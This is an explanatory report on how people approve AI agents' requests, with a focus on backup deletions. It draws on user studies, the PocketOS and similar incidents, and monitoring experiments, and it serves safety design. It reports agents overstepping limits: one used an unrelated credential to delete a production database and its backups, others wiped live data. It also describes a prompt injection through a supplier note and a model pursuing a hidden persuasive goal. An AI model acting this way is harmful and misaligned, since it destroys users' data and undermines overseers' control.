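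Test requests could help approvers catch real harmful requests despite their rarity. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and immediate feedback, helped people keep catching rare targets afterwards. A security team could send approvers harmful-looking requests that affect only disposable backups, and tell them straight away whether they decided correctly. These tests would also give the company its own failure rate to replace an invented 10%, though it would need a fair number of tests for a precise estimate. If approvers wrongly accept 4 of 20 test requests, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

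## Experiments on people approving AI agents' requests

A backup approver usually reads a few words on a screen and clicks a button. That is closer to approving an AI agent's request than to checking medicines as nurses do, with a colleague and the drug in front of them. Two user studies from 2026 measured how often people approve agents' requests that go too far. Neither recruited backup administrators, so a backup team shouldn't expect the same percentages. The differences in approval rates between types of screen are more likely to apply to backup approvals.

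### Requests that went beyond the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each earned $10 for spending about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

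In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 excess actions they saw (40.3%). Twelve allowed the request most like a backup deletion, which was to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Thirty allowed an unnecessary phone call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post about the trip.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. No real money or files were at risk either. Approving the timesheet's deletion is harder to excuse, because the deletion was permanent and did nothing for the trip.

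Participants spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the 18 requests, or just under eight seconds each, which is long enough to read a line of text but not to look anything up.

A second group of 44 people decided only 10 of the actions, because a language model had already approved the other eight. The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved the excess actions in 142 of 308 decisions (46.1%). The model's screening did not make people more likely to refuse these actions.

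### Choosing "ask" puts off the decision

The remaining 35 people wrote rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 rules on deletion.

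This group blocked 97 of 245 excess actions (39.6%), while the people who decided every action blocked 59.6%. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group late in the study, though the original sample gave a similar result.

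Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under participants' rules. Because of "ask" rules, the assistant also requested approval for 56 actions that participants had said before the task it should never take. They approved 24 of these.

The study doesn't show why this group approved so much. People who have written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, which would resemble the overcompensation Sagan feared at nuclear sites. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

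Rules reduced the number of requests per person from 18 to 10.9. But when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, this group spent only 12.9 seconds less than the people who decided every request, with an interval from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more.

In backup software, an approval requirement is an "ask" rule and a lock is a "never" rule. A company that can't decide whether to allow early deletion may choose approval as a compromise. That leaves the decision to whoever is on duty when the request arrives, who may have about eight seconds to spend on it.

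### Four versions of the same request

The other study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), changed what the approver could see. In its example, a user tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name is ordinary, so an approver can discover the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier steps and to the user's instruction.

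The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests, six of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 volunteers per screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
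| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the fourth screen shows the user's restriction in quotation, the names of the file and the recipient, and a note that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It includes no warning that sending the file would break the restriction, so the approver still has to judge whether it would.

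Harmful approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the fourth. The study doesn't give an uncertainty range for this difference. Treating all the decisions as independent gives a rough range of 19 to 43 points, but the proper range is wider because each person decided on six harmful requests. The effect is still large, and most of it came from simply showing people the facts.

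The evidence for adding the combined statement is weaker. Compared with the log, the adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 points lower (95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher), and the approval rate for legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower (interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher). Both intervals include zero, so the statement may have made no difference to people's decisions. It seemed to save about 5.4 seconds per decision (interval from 0.1 to 11.0).

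The combined statement also didn't help in the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the statement.

People refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests with the fuller fourth screen, compared with 10 with the first, and took about twice as long. The extra 17 seconds per request would take almost an hour a day for someone who approves 200 requests daily, but less than six minutes a week for a backup approver who handles 20 a week, so the fuller screen is easily worth using for backup approvals.

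### One better screen or a second approver?

Suppose a company requires two approvers, and each approves harmful requests at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured. If their errors are independent, two people using the short description both approve 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of harmful requests. With the fourth screen, they both approve 0.242 × 0.242 = 6%.

One person with the fourth screen approves 24%, which is better than two people with the short description, even if those two make mistakes independently. A company that can make only one improvement should probably improve the screen rather than add a second approver. Requiring two approvers also blocks more legitimate work. Both would approve a legitimate request 84% of the time with the short description and 74% with the fourth screen.

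Two approvers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both people read the same screen and neither sees a fact that is missing from it. Each may also make less effort when they share the job, as the nurses did. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews experiments in which people monitored the automated controls of a simulated chemical plant. Each person checked fewer of the system's decisions when working in a pair. In one experiment, the two people together checked about as many as one person working alone.

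Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence shows how much this could matter.

| Screen | One approver | Two, independent errors | Two, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 30% | 43% |
| Combined effect | 24% | 6% | 15% |

Nobody has measured which column best describes a backup team. In both, better information helps more than a second person does.

### Approval rates in coding tools

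Millions of people approve agents' requests as part of their work. In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company says this suggests many users approve by reflex.

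People may well approve AI agents' requests carelessly, but a high approval rate can't prove it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect approver refuses only those 10 and has an approval rate of 99%. An approver who accepts all 10 harmful requests and refuses 30 legitimate ones has a rate of 97%, and so looks stricter.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. This could mean that people pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but they reject plans for many reasons besides safety, such as disliking the design.

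Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. For the same reason, backup software shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button for deletions.

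### When approval doesn't prevent damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a request that didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

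Some of the uninformative requests were short and simple. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, lets the agent run whatever code is in that file, but the request doesn't show the code. The paper also reproduces a request from OpenAI's Codex in which a one-word change to a file is hard to spot in a long line of shell code.

One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A backup administrator could make the same mistake by suspending an approval rule for a clean-up and not restoring it afterwards.

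The reports don't measure how often approval fails, because people publish disasters more readily than near misses, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. They suggest that companies should watch exemptions as closely as approvals, because automatic approval appeared more than twice as often as an unclear request. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

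### A direct test of attention

To measure rubber-stamping, researchers can plant a request that the approver should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were in an ordinary coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

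Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers might also have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. Commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't work, but notes that the checker still missed 11%.

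This result is much worse than practitioners' own accounts would suggest. In Salerno and colleagues' study, practitioners said they were less willing to permit destructive actions than limited, low-risk ones.

People can recognise such commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer's blog post on scalex.dev, reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Across about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a session of routine ones and missed it 86.4% of the time. The two tests used different commands and different people, but the prevalence effect probably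 explains part of the difference in miss rates.

The game also shows that people can overlook a warning right above the button. Players approved one harmful command 64.7% of the time. Its name suggested a routine analysis, but the agent's log showed that the command would send data to an outside server.

Anthropic's study also gives some evidence on whether two checkers make independent mistakes. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Auto mode is a program, and two people trained by the same company might well have even more blind spots in common.

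### A formula for a tiring reviewer

Anthropic's testers got worse as they went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes this kind of decline with a formula. If a reviewer has already handled ℓ requests, the chance of judging the next dangerous one correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

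Here C is the reviewer's capacity, s is how much reliability falls with each request beyond C, and r_min is the lowest reliability. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 requests, 60% reliable after 45, and 20% reliable from 65 onwards.

Turan then simulated a reviewer and an automated guard handling 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The guard could allow an action or send it to the reviewer.

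| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through | If the guard sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, asking the reviewer about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan chose how the simulated reviewer's performance declines with fatigue, and says that nobody has fitted this decline to real reviewers. If real reviewers tire in the same way, sending them too many requests will reduce safety.

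Anthropic's testers got worse over time, as Turan's reviewer does. But Turan's reviewer is perfect when fresh, whereas the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session. Breaks might have prevented the later decline, but not the early misses, which were the larger problem.

### Hundreds of requests a day or twenty a week

The formula doesn't include rest, so it gives the same result for 65 requests in one afternoon as for 65 spread over a month. This seriously limits its use for backups. Anthropic says that Claude Code can ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A backup approver with 20 requests a week has about four a day, and can spend several minutes on each without much fatigue. Harmful requests will be rare in both jobs, so the backup approver may still miss one for lack of practice.

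The two approvers also have different motives. A developer usually approves requests from an agent doing the developer's own work, so refusing delays that work. A backup approver is a different person, with less to gain from agreeing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this kind of separation for overseeing agents. However, the backup approver may know little about the task and so depend more on what the screen shows.

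A company could lose these advantages by letting an AI agent manage its backups. If the agent submits 40 small deletions a day, the approver will soon be answering frequent requests, as Claude Code users do. A weekly plan listing every deletion and what will remain afterwards would be better. The plan should put the riskiest changes first, because an approver could overlook a payroll server listed among 39 test machines.

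### Planting test requests for backup approvers

Many airports already test their staff this way, adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags because real weapons are so rare (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require it, and airports also use the results to find screeners who miss too many of them. Some of the added pictures look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

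Test requests in a backup system should therefore look like ordinary work, coming through the normal queue from the usual requesters and concerning servers with believable names. Anthropic could make its test safe by changing only the text on the screen, but if a product runs approved deletions immediately, the test requests need to target disposable recovery points.

The tests should include different kinds of harm, such as an undisclosed cut in retention or the deletion of the last copy. They should also include legitimate requests that look alarming, because otherwise an approver who refuses everything will get a perfect score. In the scalex.dev game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

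Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest giving people a break, rotating them or training them further when they miss these errors. They also suggest tracking how long people take to review requests and how often they refuse. An approver who spends five seconds on every request, however complicated, is probably not looking up recovery points. But they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. For example, an approver could leave a request open for three minutes without reading it. Planted requests are harder to cheat, provided approvers can't tell them from real ones.

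### What the approval screen should show

A series of reasonable-looking backup changes can cause harm, as the invoice agent's actions did. Suppose a company keeps 30 daily payroll backups in each of two vaults. It tells an agent to reduce storage costs but keep 30 days of payroll backups. The agent first shortens retention in the second vault to 7 days. After the next clean-up, it asks to delete the "duplicate payroll backups" in the first vault. They were all duplicates before the clean-up, but 23 of them are now the only copies.

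Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for an approval screen. The table applies them to this request.

| Principle | What the approver would see |
|---|---|
| Repeat the original instruction word for word | "Reduce storage costs, but keep 30 days of payroll backups" |
| Show the exact action | Delete 30 named recovery points from the first vault |
| State the combined effect, including earlier changes | 7 payroll recovery points will remain, none older than 7 days |
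| Link each claim to evidence and admit gaps | The earlier retention change, the contents of both vaults, and "no information about copies elsewhere" |

The backup system should fill in the action and its effect from its own records, because the agent may be mistaken about what it has done. If the agent changes the request after someone approves it, the system should require a new approval.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user has seen which files changed and accepted the result. In eight of 11 tests where a task had hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. A backup product could similarly list the recovery points that a new retention period would remove, and wait for approval of the list before deleting them.

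Approvers may trust a calculated summary even when it is wrong. The program behind Hossain and colleagues' screen correctly flagged 107 of 120 harmful steps, reported insufficient information for six, and missed seven. The researchers didn't test whether people notice a false summary, so the links to the evidence are important.

Some requests don't need a person's judgement. When the same program blocked anything it classified as harmful or couldn't assess, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. A backup system could apply a much simpler rule and refuse any deletion that would leave a production server with no recovery point older than a week, no matter who had approved it.

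## The PocketOS deletion and the reason an agent gives

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. This also deleted the backups. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it didn't need anyone's approval. The agent was apparently trying to delete test data, so if an approver had asked for a reason, it would probably have given a sincere and plausible reason that was false.

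### One command, nine seconds

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a disk that Railway calls a volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system that developers keep separate from the live version, production. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. This required an API token (a credential for programs), which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command containing the volume's identifier, and Railway ran it immediately. According to Crane, the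 deletion took nine seconds.

Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Cursor has its own. Crane says both sets of safeguards failed, and argues that text in a prompt can only advise a model, so enforcement has to be built into the API and the tokens. That seems right, because a written rule can make a deletion less likely but can't block a command sent with a valid token.

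### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway published its version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The post confirms most of what Crane described. The API deleted volumes immediately and offered no way to undo it, even though customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

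The accounts differ most on what happened to the data. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says this included all the customer's data, and Tom's Hardware says the database was recovered "apparently in full". According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers set up their own, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy the data came from.

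Other customers shouldn't count on a similar recovery. In a support thread called *Volume data loss*, a user whose database tables were empty asked whether Railway had a hidden copy. Railway's support bot answered that automatic snapshots weren't available. Abdelwahab describes the disaster backups as protection against events such as hardware failure.

Crane also complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway's *Public API* manual lists narrower kinds, including a project token that works only in one environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab says the token in this case had the widest scope available, and concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Crane is therefore wrong that tokens can't be limited by environment, but he has a better case that they can't be limited by operation. The three kinds of token that customers create on the website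 differ in where they work, and the manual mentions no way to create one that can change web addresses but not delete volumes. If Crane needed the token to change web addresses in production, a project token for production could presumably have deleted the same volume.

### What Railway changed

Three weeks before the incident, Railway had added a 48-hour grace period for deleting whole projects from the command line (Railway, 2026). The agent used the API for deleting volumes, which still had no grace period. Safeguarding only the deletion methods people normally use does little against a program that can use any of them.

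Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extended the 48-hour window to volume deletions through the API. Railway now also delays deletion of the attached backups. Apparently nobody can shorten the window. When a customer in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) wanted a volume gone sooner, the support bot replied that even Railway's staff couldn't speed up the deletion. The window is therefore a short lock that an intruder can't reduce before deleting.

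A two-day window would have given PocketOS plenty of time, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It might be too short for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter. The window covers deleted volumes, but an agent with a database login could empty the tables and leave the volume in place.

None of these changes requires a second person's approval. Railway's configuration command requires an extra option before an agent session can make destructive changes, but the agent can add that option itself. This may stop an agent that doesn't realise a change is destructive. The PocketOS agent meant to delete a volume, so it would probably have added the option.

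The storage arrangement hasn't changed either. Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, says that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project.

### What an approver might have seen

No approver was involved in the deletion, so nobody knows what the agent would have written to one. The best clue is its answer when Crane asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's identifier.

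Crane gives this explanation too much weight by calling it a confession. A language model can write a fluent explanation of an earlier action without a reliable record of what led to it, and Crane's question invited an admission of fault. But the explanation fits the task, so a request might well have read "Delete staging volume to fix credential mismatch."

The agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and its reason would have sounded technically plausible. Developers sometimes wipe a test database to clear a login fault, because some databases set their password only when they first start on an empty disk. A cautious approver might have phoned the developer, who would have truthfully confirmed that the agent was working on staging. As with the Citibank payment, checking what the requester intended would have made the approver more confident in a mistake.

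The table applies the approval designs to this request, as if each had covered Railway volumes.

| Design | What the approver would probably have seen | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Role grant, as in Azure | The role, its duration and the agent's reason, but no volume | Approval, after which the agent could delete any volume the role covered |
| Deletion queue, as in IBM's software | The command and the volume's identifier or name | Depends on whether the approver looked up the volume |
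| Quorum, as at Rubrik or Commvault | The same request, sent to several people | Depends on how many of them looked up the volume |
| Lock, as in AWS | Nothing | Locked backups would have survived, though the live database might not |

Veeam's software would have automatically refused a deletion sent through its API, which would have worked better here than any of the approvals.

An approval rule might not have applied, because the agent asked to delete a disk rather than a backup. The backups disappeared too because of where Railway kept them. A rule that covered only a "delete backup" command would have allowed this, and it would also miss a cut in retention. Companies should require approval for any operation that deletes recovery points, even as a side effect.

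### The fact that would have exposed the error

Showing the approver the exact command would not have helped much. The command that Crane published identifies its target only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". The string is accurate, but it looks harmless, and an approver could not have told from it whether the target was a staging volume.

The approver needed to know what was on the disk. "This volume holds the production database" contradicts a request to delete a staging volume, and an approver can see that without understanding credentials or disks. The number of attached backups is less useful for spotting the contradiction, because a staging volume can have backups too, but it helps the approver judge how bad a mistake would be. Learning that the newest copy elsewhere was three months old would have given most people a reason to stop, even if they believed the rest of the request.

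A simple label could still have misled them. If two environments share one identifier, as the agent's later answer suggests is possible, a screen might correctly show "staging" but leave out production. The screen should list every service and environment that uses the volume, and when each last wrote to it.

Adding approvers is a poor substitute for that information. If each approver has a 30% chance of looking up the volume and approves whenever they don't, one approver lets the request through 70% of the time. A 2 of 3 quorum lets it through 78.4% of the time, because when each person is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. Even a 3 of 3 rule would let it through 34.3% of the time. If the screen named the production database and 95% of approvers noticed, one approver would let the request through only 5% of the time.

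### Other deletions with a plausible explanation

Another company lost live data in a similar way in February 2026, when the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, so it erased the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, says that this deleted two and a half years of course submissions and all the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database in about a day.

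"Removing duplicates" would have sounded convincing to an approver because it describes routine housekeeping and suggests that nothing unique is at risk. The approver could have found the error only by asking what each item duplicated.

A month after the PocketOS incident, a user of Railway's own agent asked it why a database had crashed. The user, danniel-porto (2026), reports in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent said the volume might be corrupted, then replaced it with an empty one. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. Railway holds its agent's destructive changes until the user reviews them, which seems to have saved the data. But the reviewer was the same person who had asked for help, and evidently found the status of the changes hard to follow.

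### Do people respond to any reason at all?

The best-known evidence on stated reasons is a photocopier experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The researchers approached 120 people who were about to use a copier in a university library and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard that the experimenter had "to make copies", which adds no information, and the rest heard that the experimenter was in a rush. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

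| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

For big favours, the empty reason made no difference. The real one seemed to help, but that result was not statistically significant. Popular accounts often report only the top row and conclude that any reason will do.

Each group in the top row also had only about 15 people. The rise from 60% to 93% has a rough 95% range of 5 to 61 percentage points. When both sizes of favour are combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% when given an empty one, with a range for the difference from 9 points lower to 34 points higher. One of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to find.

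A partial replication by Valerie Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people evidently did pay attention to the content of the reason. People at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter gave a reason within the experimenter's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when the experimenter claimed to feel ill. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Langer's group replied that people sometimes pay attention and sometimes don't, which is a more cautious claim than most readers took from the original paper.

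Langer and colleagues also tested written requests, which are closer to an approval queue. They posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people picked from the telephone directory, varying whether the covering letter had the expected form. Among the doctors, 55% returned the questionnaire when the letter had the expected form and 32% when it didn't. The pattern reversed among the other recipients, at 20% and 37%. The researchers suggested afterwards that these people were used to a different kind of letter. That may be true, but it needs another test because they proposed it after seeing the results.

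Approving a deletion may have enormous consequences, but Langer and colleagues measured the size of a favour by the effort that agreeing takes. By that measure it is a very small favour, since the approver only has to click "Approve", while refusing can mean an awkward conversation. The comparison is loose because an approver, unlike a stranger at a copier, has a duty to check the request. Still, it adds to the case for making approvers enter the number of recovery points at risk.

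### When the requester can argue back

An AI agent can answer questions and keep making its case, whereas a reason in a form is fixed. Research on how persuasive language models are has mostly covered politics and marketing. Studies disagree on whether tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive, according to the summary in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment is more relevant because one of its four situations involved permission to access files.

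In the study, 120 people recruited online each had four conversations with a model. They made a decision after each conversation, or several during it when the subject was file access. In two of the four conversations, the model had a hidden goal that went against the person's interests, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. In the file-access version, a coding agent tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. People did what the hidden goal required 65.4% of the time. Some might have made the same choice anyway, so the share the model persuaded is probably lower.

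The researchers gave some participants a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and sent private warnings but couldn't block anything. With the warden, the hidden goal succeeded 30.4% of the time. Success fell by 39 percentage points for file access but only 19 for hiring, where the drop wasn't statistically significant. Success fell even though the warden was a weaker model than the one it monitored, which is encouraging for a company that can't be sure its checker is as capable as its agents.

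The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the model had no hidden goal, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 points less often with a warden than without one. This did little harm in the file-access conversations, because users usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the particular files the agent needed. A backup approver asked to allow a volume's deletion could likewise suggest detaching it first and deleting it the next week if nothing breaks.

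A warden of this kind might not have helped at PocketOS. It looks for signs that one side is steering the other, and a request based on an honest mistake may contain none. If the warden had read only the conversation, it would have found a consistent account of a staging fault. It would have needed access to Railway's record of what the volume held to find the error.

The source of the description seems to matter for automated approvers too. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of bad requests when given the agent's description and 98% when given a description generated from the operation itself.

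None of these experiments tested an agent's reasons on people who approve backup deletions. The strangers at the copier had no training and nothing to look up, and the people in the warden study weren't protecting an employer's data. The results are good grounds for caution about an agent's reasons, but they don't show how often a company's approvers would be fooled by one.

### The case for asking why

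Removing the reason from the request altogether would be a mistake, because many legitimate deletions look alarming and an approver without an explanation must either phone someone every time or guess. Folkes's results suggest that people can tell a good reason from a poor one, at least when the difference is obvious.

An approver can also check the stated reason against what the request would delete. If PocketOS had been moving to a new database that week, a request to delete the old production volume with no reason given might have looked like planned work. A false reason that mentioned "staging" would have made the mistake obvious, provided the screen also showed what the volume contained.

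Some invented figures show how much more a checked reason is worth than a plausible one. Say that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that 95% of legitimate requests come with a plausible reason, and that 80% of harmful ones do too. The chance that a request is harmful, given a plausible reason, is

(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.95) = 0.00084

or about 1 in 1,190. The approver has read a good explanation and learned almost nothing. A reason that makes no sense is more informative, because it raises the chance to about 1 in 250.

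The approver could also compare the reason with the system's own record of the target. If the two match in 99% of legitimate requests and 5% of harmful ones, a match lowers the chance of harm to about 1 in 20,000. The benefit would be smaller against a dishonest requester who understands the check, since they could pick a target that fits their story. The check should help most with sincere mistakes, because a requester who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to hide it.

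Software can make some of these comparisons before a person gets involved. The request form could have separate fields for the environment, the service and whether another copy exists. If the agent enters "staging" and the volume's record lists production, the system can reject the request and show why. The agent might correct the field and try again, so a rejected request should go to a person with both versions of the answer.
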